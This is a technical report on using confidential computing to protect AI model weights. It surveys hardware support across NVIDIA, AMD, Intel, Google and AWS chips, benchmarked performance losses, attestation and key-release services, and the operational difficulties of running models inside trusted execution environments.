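| AMD EPYC 9005 (Turin) | SEV-SNP | Used in an NVIDIA example configuration |
| Intel fourth-generation Xeon (Sapphire Rapids) | TDX | Early access for select customers when NVIDIA introduced the H100 feature |
| Intel fifth-generation Xeon (Emerald Rapids) | TDX | Supported |
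| Intel Xeon 6 with performance cores (Granite Rapids) | TDX | Supported |

A supported processor may not be safe. NVIDIA's list of supported processors includes AMD's Milan generation, from which Shen and Qin extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys. A developer who has stopped releasing decryption keys to Milan servers for that reason can't use the GPUs in them confidentially, even if the GPUs are new.

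### The evidence on Google's TPUs

The claim that TPUs don't support confidential computing comes from a Google representative at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop in October 2025. Jang had read two blog posts suggesting that TPUv7 (Ironwood) supported it, but the representative told her it did not. She added that more demand might get it onto Google's roadmap.

Other evidence suggests that Google's own chips lacked confidential computing. In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under the highest security level in its safety framework, so the company saw a use for such chips before it had them. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google announced a preview of its Gemini models for customers' own premises, with confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Google would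 have needed another company's chips if its own could not support this, though it may have had other reasons for using them.

The claim was probably correct when the representative made it, because she worked for the company and had no reason to play down its product. But it is one person's remark, reported secondhand, and Google could have added support since then.

Jang also points out that TPUs have no documented hardware encryption of their memory, but that alone would not rule out a TEE. The H100 does not encrypt its memory either, as she notes, and relies on access controls to keep the host out. A TPU would need equivalent controls and a way to prove to the owner of the weights that those controls are on.

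### Why an update cannot add the missing parts

A firmware update cannot add confidential computing to older accelerators, because they lack parts that a manufacturer has to build into the chip. An update can activate circuits that a chip already contains. NVIDIA, for example, specifies a minimum firmware version for confidential mode on Blackwell servers.

Older GPUs lack the secret signing key that NVIDIA fuses into newer ones during manufacture, and a software update can't safely add one. The update would pass through the host, whose operator could copy the key and sign false attestations with it. Encrypting the update so that only the intended GPU could open it wouldn't solve this, because the GPU would need a secret of its own to decrypt it and doesn't have one.

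The chip also needs encryption engines. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes circuits that use AES-GCM, a method that also detects tampering, to encrypt data entering or leaving the GPU. Unlike the memory encryption in server CPUs, these engines mix a changing value into every message.

A programmer could write the same cipher as an ordinary GPU program, but the host could read the program and its key from memory. The program would also take computing time from the model and have trouble encrypting data as fast as the links between GPUs can carry it. According to VentureBeat, a Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with other GPUs, and a Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6.

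Finally, the hardware must control every route into the accelerator's memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host's driver can read and write that memory, and debugging connections can also give access to it. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable the debugging port. They also stop the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote repairs, from reaching a customer's data.

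NVIDIA tried a more limited protection on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and Microsoft offered it to some Azure customers in a private preview. NVIDIA called it Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing. The full version required new hardware features, which NVIDIA's engineers requested late in the H100's development.

Google may have more room to improve TPUv7, which already has a root of trust, secure boot and secured debugging functions. Firmware might be able to build on these, but outsiders can't tell whether the chip has the other circuits this would require.

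### Faster connections between CPU and accelerator

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO let an approved device read and write the CVM's memory directly, so the CVM and the GPU don't need a staging buffer between them.

Both use TDISP, a protocol for bringing devices such as GPUs inside the boundary of a TEE. The CVM first authenticates the device and confirms that it is trustworthy. The hardware at each end of the connection then encrypts the traffic and checks it for tampering, so software no longer has to encrypt the data and copy it into the buffer.

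The main benefit is speed, but the change also widens the choice of devices. Intel (2026) lists network cards and storage devices as well as GPUs, and says TDX Connect works with accelerators from several vendors. A protected network card would be particularly useful for models that run on multiple servers.

TDX Connect does little for existing machines because it needs recent hardware and software. Intel requires a Xeon 6 processor with performance cores, an updated TDX module, an operating system that supports the feature, and a sixth-generation PCIe device with TDISP. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the encrypted traffic. In the same Intel report, Microsoft's head of product for Azure confidential computing describes the Azure version as in early development.

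Encrypting the connection to a GPU doesn't give the GPU a TEE. Jang explains that AMD's Instinct GPUs can use SEV-TIO but have no secure enclave of their own. Encryption protects the weights from someone who taps the connection, but once they arrive, the GPU can't isolate them itself. The arrangement also inherits the weaknesses of the CPU's TEE.

### A model too large for one server

For large models, the connections between accelerators are as important as the accelerators themselves. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, occupy 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 GPUs. A standard server holds eight, so the developer needs two servers. Their 16 GPUs have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves some room for the data that the model computes from users' prompts.

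Each server's CVM decrypts its share of the weights and passes it to the GPUs in the usual way. The weights normally stay on those GPUs. They move between GPUs only if the developer loads them into one GPU and copies them to others, or later rearranges them to balance the work.

Each part of the model has to keep passing intermediate results, which are lists of numbers, to the next part. These results travel over NVLink inside a server and over the data-centre network between servers.

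| Connection | What crosses it | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Weights during loading, prompts, answers | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected rack |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Intermediate results, sometimes weights | Not encrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Protected across 72 GPUs |
| Server to server, or rack to rack, over the network | Intermediate results, sometimes weights | Developer must encrypt | Developer must encrypt | Developer must encrypt |

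#### Connections inside the server

On Hopper, combining several GPUs requires a mode called Protected PCIe, which works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches and assigns all of them to one CVM. Because the switches are inside the CVM too, the host's software should be unable to read the traffic between GPUs. That traffic is unencrypted, so someone who could tap the circuit board could read it, although tapping these very fast connections is probably much harder than fitting an interposer into a memory slot.

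Such a tap would mainly endanger users' data, since the intermediate results depend on the prompt. These results could also help a thief copy the model. If he recorded one block's inputs and outputs for a great many prompts, he could train a substitute for that block. This should be easier than imitating the whole model from its final answers, because each block does a much smaller job.

Blackwell closes this gap for up to eight GPUs and may also make the second server unnecessary. Supermicro lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each GPU in a B300 server, so all eight provide 2,304 gigabytes and four can hold the model's weights. The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had put B200 servers with encrypted NVLink into production, with attestation for both the CPU and the GPUs. The announcement suggests that the feature is now in use outside the laboratory, though Corvex was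 describing its own product.

Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 of its Vera CPUs and the connections between them. The example model would fit in a small part of the rack.

#### Connections between servers

NVIDIA says its confidential containers do not cover network security outside the hardware enclave. The design guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover connections between accelerators. A developer with two H100 servers therefore has to provide its own protection for the network traffic between them.

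Before the two CVMs exchange anything, each should check the other's attestation. Otherwise the host could connect one of them to a fake partner and collect the intermediate results. After these checks, the CVMs can set up an encrypted channel, but the data have to go from the GPU through its CVM, across the network, and through the other CVM to the second GPU. In ordinary clusters, network cards often read GPU memory directly, which is faster but would carry unencrypted data out of the protected region.

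The amount of data to encrypt depends on where the developer divides the model. Suppose the model represents each token as 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 32 kilobytes. If one server runs the first half of the layers and a second runs the rest, each token's 32 kilobytes cross the network once. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is 320 megabytes a second, which software can encrypt without much trouble.

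The developer could instead spread every layer across all 16 GPUs. If the model has 100 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice in each, the same data cross 200 times per token. The traffic rises to at least 64 gigabytes a second, and every exchange must wait for encryption. So a developer with Hopper servers should split the model between the servers by layer and keep the frequent exchanges on NVLink, even though Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted.

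Training is less flexible because it usually involves many more servers, which constantly exchange data. Jang writes that Hopper does not support confidential computing for large-scale training, a limitation that Blackwell is only beginning to address.

### Options for existing machines

#### Attaching an unprotected accelerator

If a developer attaches an unprotected accelerator to a TEE on the CPU, the server can limit access to the accelerator to the processor cores assigned to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest one-way memory areas, such as one that the TEE may write to but only the accelerator may read.

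They still call the approach "not airtight". Someone who taps the unencrypted connection while the model loads can record the weights without first building a dictionary of ciphertexts. The accelerator also can't prove which firmware it runs, so the developer has to trust that nobody has replaced the firmware.

Another danger arises if the hypervisor controls which virtual machine may use the accelerator. A dishonest administrator could wait until the weights have loaded, reassign the accelerator to their own virtual machine and try to read what is left in the accelerator's memory. Attaching the accelerator to a virtual machine therefore helps protect against another customer on the same server or an intruder with limited access, but not against the host's operator.

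#### Running on the CPU alone

An owner of older GPUs can run a model entirely on a supported CPU, inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so that the weights never reach an accelerator. The CVM provides isolation and attestation, but interposers, side channels and flaws in the CPU's trusted execution environment remain risks.

CPUs are too slow for the largest models. If a model has 1,000 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for each token, the processor has to read all 1,000 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. A CPU that reads 500 gigabytes a second from memory needs two seconds. VentureBeat gives about 8 terabytes a second for a Blackwell GPU, so eight of these GPUs could read the weights in about 16 milliseconds. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would run faster on both kinds of processor, but the CPU would still be much slower. CPUs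 are a more realistic choice for small models, such as a classifier that screens prompts.

#### Disguising the data

Researchers have proposed ways to use an untrusted GPU without exposing the user's data to it. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a table of weights, *W*, by a list of numbers, *x*, that comes from the prompt. The CPU's TEE can pick a random list *r*, calculate *Wr* in advance, and send the GPU *x + r*, which looks random, instead of *x*. The GPU returns *W(x + r)*, which equals *Wx + Wr*, and the TEE subtracts *Wr* to get *Wx*.

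The GPU needs *W* to do this, so the method protects prompts but not weights. The TEE could disguise the weights too by adding a random table *R*, but it would then have to calculate *Rx* to correct the result, which is as much work as calculating *Wx* itself. A simpler *R* would reduce the work but hide the weights less well. The data must also return to the CPU for the steps between multiplications, which slows the model down. The method may still be worthwhile for a company that serves an open-weight model on old GPUs, because those weights are already public.

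Other research designs place a trusted controller between the CPU and the GPU. The owner can then keep the GPU but has to add new hardware to every server. Someone who can tap the link between the controller and the GPU may still see plaintext.

#### Limiting the operator's access

AWS's Nitro servers, which restrict what operators can do, are the clearest example of protection that doesn't depend on the accelerator. But Jang notes that Nitro Enclaves have historically worked only on the CPU, and that Trainium and Inferentia have no documented equivalent of NVIDIA's protection.

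A developer that uses Trainium therefore depends on AWS's design, its contract terms and an outside review of that design. This protection is reasonable for many models because it restricts ordinary administrators, who would otherwise be the easiest people to bribe. The weights are still exposed to AWS itself, to a flaw in Nitro and to an insider who can open the server. The protection also can't be moved to a customer's premises or a small hosting company, because it depends on AWS operating the machines.

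#### Keeping sensitive models on new machines

A developer with a mixed fleet can reserve its supported machines for its most valuable models and run less sensitive ones elsewhere. The key service can enforce this because an older GPU can't produce a valid attestation, but its policy has to require evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU. Otherwise, a genuine CVM with an unprotected GPU attached will pass and receive the key. The policy also needs to establish that the GPU and CPU belong to the same machine, because Chuang and colleagues showed that a GPU attestation can be borrowed from another machine.

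This is probably the best option for a developer that already owns enough suitable servers, but it uses them less flexibly. NVIDIA requires all GPUs on a host running its protected containers to be in confidential mode and belong to one virtual machine, so a small model may leave most of a server idle.

Developers want to run their best models on every chip they can get. Anthropic trains and deploys models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, according to Jang. If the same weights run on all of them, a thief can ignore the NVIDIA servers and attack whichever machines are least protected. Restricting a model to supported hardware removes those copies but leaves the developer with less capacity for the model its customers want most. The developer will be tempted to make exceptions whenever demand rises, and a single exception puts the weights back on an unprotected machine.

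#### Replacement

Where new hardware would close a security gap, operators can replace their old GPUs, and part of the fleet will be due for replacement anyway. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70 to 80% in two years. If the decline continued at that rate, computing time would be worth 4 to 9% of its original value after four years, so retiring a four-year-old GPU for security reasons would cost its owner comparatively little.

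New machines take time to come into use, however. Microsoft had its first rack of GB200 GPUs running in October 2024, but Lockwood found that OpenAI released no model trained even partly on such racks until at least December 2025. Developers may start serving models on new hardware sooner than they finish training on it, but a requirement to use it would still need a transition period. Replacing old machines also wouldn't fix the CPU's weaknesses, since the newest servers are still vulnerable to interposers.

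A newer TPU or Trainium chip may not help. Unless Google and AWS add the missing features, a developer would have to move the model to NVIDIA's GPUs, which could mean rewriting software and giving up much of its computing supply.

### How much installed computing power is affected

Vendors' support pages list what each chip can do, but not how many of those chips are in use. Even a count of GPUs by generation would overstate protection, because a Hopper or Blackwell GPU provides confidential computing only with a suitable CPU, the right firmware and confidential mode switched on. An estimate would also have to include TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs, and weight each chip by its speed, since one new GPU can do the work of several old ones.

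The share of NVIDIA's installed computing power that can protect a large model should rise quickly, whether or not owners turn the protection on. The company was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month, or 864,000 a year.

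Other manufacturers may follow NVIDIA if their customers ask for confidential computing. Jang learned at the 2025 workshop that NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs six years earlier because one customer wanted them. Google and AWS could have a similar reason to start if a few large developers made confidential computing a condition of their next orders, although the chips already in their data centres would still lack it.

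## Cost and readiness for large-scale use

Even with suitable hardware, a developer that uses confidential computing needs more servers, because each one answers fewer requests. Its engineers also have to run machines that they can't easily look inside. The slowdown is now small on a single well-configured server, but running a model across many servers is harder, and so is handling updates, faults and outages.

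### Measured losses

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on confidential and ordinary virtual machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each machine had an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD processor. The confidential machine produced 4.4 to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, and the loss shrank with longer prompts or more simultaneous requests.

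Losses were larger on an H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and TDX. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla-owned Anonym tested Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B there in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). When requests arrived at a fixed rate, confidential computing reduced total output by 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected machine's output, not the unprotected machine's.

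Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token, but this was measured on an overloaded server. The researchers sent Mistral ten requests a second, although it never completed more than 1.54 a second in a separate test, so most of the wait was probably spent in a queue. The separate test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, is more useful for planning. In that test, the protected Qwen server reached its limit at 32 requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40. A developer that measured only light traffic could therefore buy too few protected machines.

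The two H100 studies used different processors, clouds, models and loads. Wang and colleagues did not record where the time went, so it is unclear which difference caused the larger loss.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, provides the most detailed measurements. Both work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential cloud services and benefits if customers believe the overhead is low. But their method is careful. They ran every comparison on the same server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only whether confidential computing was on.

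Confidential computing reduced the throughput of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. These tests used 32 simultaneous requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14.4%. A small model, Qwen3-8B, lost 34 to 39% on one GPU with an unmodified release of SGLang, a common model-serving program.

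NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance for its B300 GPUs with confidential computing enabled. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model under 14 combinations of prompt length and load, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two combinations reached 98%, and eight lost 3.5% or more. NVIDIA's figures are broadly consistent with the low results on the B200, but both sets come from companies that sell the technology.

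### Why protected servers are slower

The GPU does arithmetic at almost the same speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced it to a fixed delay on each operation and to the encryption of traffic between GPUs.

The fixed delay arises because the CPU must send the GPU a command to start each of the many small programs, called kernels, that make up a model's computation. In confidential mode, these commands go through an encrypted channel, which raises the time for each from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In the researchers' tests, vLLM, another serving program, sent about 185 commands per step. A step produces one new token for every request in the batch. The extra 12 microseconds per command added about 2.3 milliseconds to each step.

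With eight requests in the batch, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.8 with it, so throughput fell by a third. But the added 2.3 milliseconds stays the same at any batch size. If a larger batch makes the unprotected step last 15 milliseconds, confidential computing lengthens it by only 15%.

Software can remove most of the added delay by recording the whole sequence of GPU commands once, as a "CUDA graph", and then sending it as a single command. In a simplified test, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one when the CPU sent the commands separately, and 1.04 times as long when it sent a graph.

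Another cause of the 34 to 39% loss on unmodified SGLang is that confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each new token is copied to the CPU. Normally the GPU would already be working on the next token. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time in confidential mode, down from 74%. A larger batch does not fix this, but moving the copying to a separate worker does. With that patch and others, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in most of the tests.

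The larger model spends more time computing each token and so hides a fixed delay better, which means this comparison only partly shows the effect of the patches. However, the researchers also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected machine. When they wrote, the standard releases of the serving programs did not yet include the main patch, so a company that installs ordinary software may see a performance loss ten times the headline figure.

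Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds a separate overhead that software can reduce but not remove. Encryption takes up 10 to 18% of NVLink bandwidth and makes short messages take about four times as long. The effect on the whole service depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. If they spend a fifth of each step on it and encryption makes the exchanges 11% longer, the step takes about 2% longer.

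Larger batches don't reduce this performance loss, because they also bring more data to encrypt. In NVIDIA's B300 test with shorter prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128. Most of the traffic that causes this loss occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the delay takes up a larger share of the total time when answers are short.

A developer can reduce the traffic between GPUs by dividing the model among fewer of them. Running MiniMax on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss from confidential computing and reduced total output by only 6%. That would be a good trade even without confidential computing, since it frees four GPUs for other work.

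Training requires more constant data exchange, and the researchers measured a slowdown of 11 to 13% on eight GPUs in their better configurations. A developer that trains its most sensitive models inside a TEE also has to budget for this slowdown.

### What the losses mean in machines

If confidential computing reduces each GPU's output by a fraction *L*, a developer needs 1,000 / (1 − *L*) protected GPUs to match 1,000 unprotected ones. A 3% loss requires about 31 more GPUs, and a 40% loss requires about 667 more. The second figure is higher than 400 because the additional GPUs also lose 40% of their output.

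| Test | Throughput lost | Extra GPUs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| B200, MiniMax on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% | 15 |
| B200, MiniMax on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% | 31 |
| B300, NVIDIA's own tests | 1.0 to 7.5% | 10 to 81 |
| H100, Chrapek and colleagues | 4.4 to 7.5% | 46 to 81 |
| B200, MiniMax on eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% | 168 |
| H100, Wang and colleagues, fixed request rate | 15.0 to 17.5% | 177 to 211 |
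| B200, small model on unmodified SGLang | 34.4 to 38.9% | 524 to 637 |

Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. At that price, 31 extra GPUs cost just under $1 million and 667 cost $20 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. Most of the difference comes from software, so a large developer would save money by paying engineers to patch and tune its serving program. For such a company, lost throughput on a single server is a weak reason to refuse confidential computing. A small firm that relies on standard releases has more reason to wait until those releases include the patches.

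The table covers steady traffic only. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar single-H100 services start by reserving 15 to 25% more capacity and then test with their own traffic. Operators may also need more ordinary memory. NVIDIA tells them in its operations guide to give the host twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use, because of a problem in some versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines.

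For a small model with little traffic, a protected CPU may be cheaper than a protected GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared rental prices and found that the GPU cost up to twice as much per token when few requests ran together, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel, which made the CPUs, supplied hardware and support for the study. The result is still plausible for a model such as a lightly used classifier, which would leave most of an expensive GPU idle.

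### Services that span many servers

All these GPU tests ran on a single server, but the largest AI services run across many. Some use one group of machines to read prompts and another to generate answers, and must send the KV cache between them. Asad and Grunseid report that on their platform this data has to take a slower route through the CPU at each end, but they did not measure the delay.

In an earlier measurement that Chrapek and colleagues cite, confidential H100 machines exchanged data at 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. At those speeds, a 12-gigabyte cache would take four seconds to move instead of 0.3, a delay that a user would notice. The newer standards that let a CVM connect securely to devices should remove the detour once GPUs and network cards both support them. Until someone tests a large service of this kind, a developer shouldn't assume that a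 loss of 1 to 3% on one server will hold across hundreds.

### Building and updating the software

Customers who want to check that a protected image matches its published source need a reproducible build, which is hard to achieve. If the compiler records the time or processes files in a different order, two builds of the same source won't match, even if neither was tampered with. Engineers have to fix the version of every component and remove these sources of variation.

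A model server has many software components. For its benchmark, NVIDIA lists the guest operating system and its kernel, the GPU driver, the CUDA software for programming GPUs, the SGLang model-serving software, a library for communication between GPUs, an encryption library and two patches. Outsiders cannot rebuild all of these, because parts of CUDA are not open source. For those parts, they can confirm that the image contains the files NVIDIA published, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what the files do.

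OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, says that two independent builds of one of its development kits produced identical output across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. This is a modest success, since the kit is written in Python and handles keys and policies. Identical builds would be harder to produce for a full serving program, which includes compiled GPU code.

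Each update also changes the measurements that the key service has to accept, and several companies issue updates. Suppose the developer is replacing its serving image while the data centre installs new GPU firmware and a new TDX module. Partway through, a server may have the old or new version of each, so there are eight legitimate combinations. If the key service accepts only the final combination, most servers will lose access to the weights when they restart. If it checks each component separately, it will accept all eight, including some that nobody has tested. The developer can avoid both problems by updating one component at a time, but this takes longer and leaves known flaws unpatched in the meantime.

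Cloud engineers normally rely on Kubernetes to start and replace containers automatically. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) acknowledges that TEEs do not fit easily into this workflow because they require attestation and have special operating rules. Red Hat was working with Tinfoil, an open-source project, on a way for the platform to create a CVM for a container and handle attestation and decryption itself, so that developers could keep their usual tools. The company stated that this work was not part of its supported products, so a business that adopted it could not count on Red Hat to fix it.

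### Dependence on attestation services

Attestations have to be verified, and the chip makers offer services to do this. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks the evidence from the GPU and CPU against a list of known good values. Kerner reports that the approved hardware and software values for Cohere's Model Vault are registered with Intel's Trust Authority, which confirms that a CVM matches them when it starts.

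Chip makers' attestation services save developers from writing their own verifiers, where mistakes are easy to make and can do serious harm. But they also give the chip maker some control over whether a model can run. If the service fails, servers that are already running can continue, because attestation normally happens only at start-up, but new servers can't start and crashed ones can't restart. A developer that requests fresh attestations at regular intervals, to guard against outdated evidence, may lose its running servers too.

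The developer can run its own verifier, but it still needs certificates, reference values and notices of revoked keys from the manufacturers. It could keep local copies so that the verifier works during an outage, but it might then accept a chip whose key the manufacturer had recently revoked. How old the developer should let the copies get depends on whether an hour of downtime would do more harm than an hour at risk of accepting revoked keys.

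The services also produce different kinds of records. OPAQUE (2026) calls this a "vendor-by-vendor patchwork" and announced a common format, TRACE, in August. It developed TRACE with AMD, Intel and others and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. OPAQUE sells products in this market, but its complaint is fair, because a developer that keeps a second processor type as a backup has to maintain two sets of attestation rules.

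### Finding faults and recovering from them

The isolation that keeps attackers from watching a program also makes it harder for engineers to maintain. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's usual tool for tracing GPU programs disables GPU tracing in confidential mode. The GPU's ordinary event timers can also return negative durations. NVIDIA restricts these tools deliberately because precise timings could leak secrets.

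The unreliable timers can also slow the model down. Serving programs often try several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so a bad timer may lead them to choose a slow one. One of the patches uses a different clock to avoid this. For other faults, engineers have to rely on total output and what they can see from the CPU.

Debug mode restores some of the diagnostic detail, but a sound key-release policy prevents a machine in that mode from decrypting the real weights. Engineers therefore have to reproduce faults on a test machine with substitute weights, where a fault that depends on the real model or on one customer's prompts may never appear.

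The researchers encountered a fault of this kind when earlier programs left the GPU in a state where it reported being fully busy but worked more slowly. One early test appeared to show a 16% performance loss when the true figure was 2%. A restart fixed the problem. The researchers present this as advice for people running benchmarks, not as a defect in live services, but an operator who saw the same symptom might easily blame encryption and buy more GPUs.

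After attestation, the operator sets a "ready state" that allows the GPU to accept work. According to NVIDIA, if someone sets it back to zero, the driver fails to load, and the operator can recover only by resetting the entire virtual machine. On a server where one virtual machine holds all eight GPUs, this reset interrupts everything running on them.

The reset machine has to boot, pass attestation, obtain the key and reload the weights over the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid report that this connection ran at about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs share 1,000 gigabytes of weights, each has to load 125 gigabytes. That takes between 12 and 36 seconds instead of about two and a half, provided the GPUs load in parallel and the storage can keep up.

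Half a minute is tolerable for one server, but the researchers did not measure start-up or attestation, which could take longer. After a power cut, hundreds of servers might also contact the key service at once. Confidential AI notes that machines in a large service start and stop all the time, so they need a way to recover long-lived secrets after a restart and share them with other machines. A developer should rehearse restarting a whole site, including the key service, before moving an important model into TEEs.

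### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released in September 2026, gives a good idea of how mature the surrounding software is. It is for developers whose models run on customers' own machines, and it puts the conditions for releasing a model's key into a signed file so that each developer doesn't have to invent its own format.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a manifest in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the model weights and lists the serving images and hardware evidence that the developer accepts. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key service records which manifest they approved, because otherwise a requester could supply a different policy with valid signatures. The service then follows the usual key-release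 procedure.

After the key is released, the standard also requires the serving program to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and erase the key if the permission lapses. This lets the developer withdraw a model from a customer, which an ordinary key service cannot do once it has handed over the key. Withdrawal depends on the program having a reliable clock, since a host that could slow the clock could extend a permission past its expiry. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from memory.

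OPAQUE published a test suite of 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key while the model runs, and the records that link a modified model to the original. OPAQUE's own software passes all 91. In a separate example, the key service released a placeholder key when Siddique gave it an approved measurement, but refused to release one when he gave it the measurement of an altered serving program.

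None of this involved a real TEE, because the suite is meant to run on any computer, and an ordinary one cannot produce genuine attestations. The suite uses invented certificates instead of the manufacturers' for CPUs and skips the cryptographic checks for GPUs. A pass shows that the software handles simulated evidence correctly, but does not show whether it can distinguish a genuine GPU from a fake one.

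The suite could at least include an attestation recorded from a real GPU, which would test the signature check. It should also include a genuine attestation taken from another machine, the method Chuang and colleagues used against NVIDIA's check. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. That is more relevant evidence, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard.

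OPAQUE acknowledges these limits. Siddique calls the 91 checks a self-test, not an independent certification, and warns that the manifest does not make an approved program safe. The company does not claim to have solved the problem of extracted attestation keys, and the specification has not reached version 1.0. A developer could reasonably use it in a trial, but not yet to protect a valuable model.

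### Audits and experience in production

Performance tests don't measure whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume that it does, and Wang and colleagues turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, for their tests. An auditor might not approve the fastest configuration, so a developer should have the same configuration audited and benchmarked.

The audits of WhatsApp's private AI service found flaws that speed tests would not reveal. If Cohere publishes its serving software as planned, auditors could look for similar flaws in it.

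NVIDIA says its confidential computing will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from Apple's AI features that need a server. This could test the technology at a scale that few business services reach, though Apple mainly wants to protect its users' data rather than its model weights.

Before entrusting a valuable model to a provider, a developer should ask for operating records as well as benchmarks. The most useful records would show how often attestation rejected a healthy server, how long servers took to return after a fault, and how many times staff loosened the release policy to end an outage.
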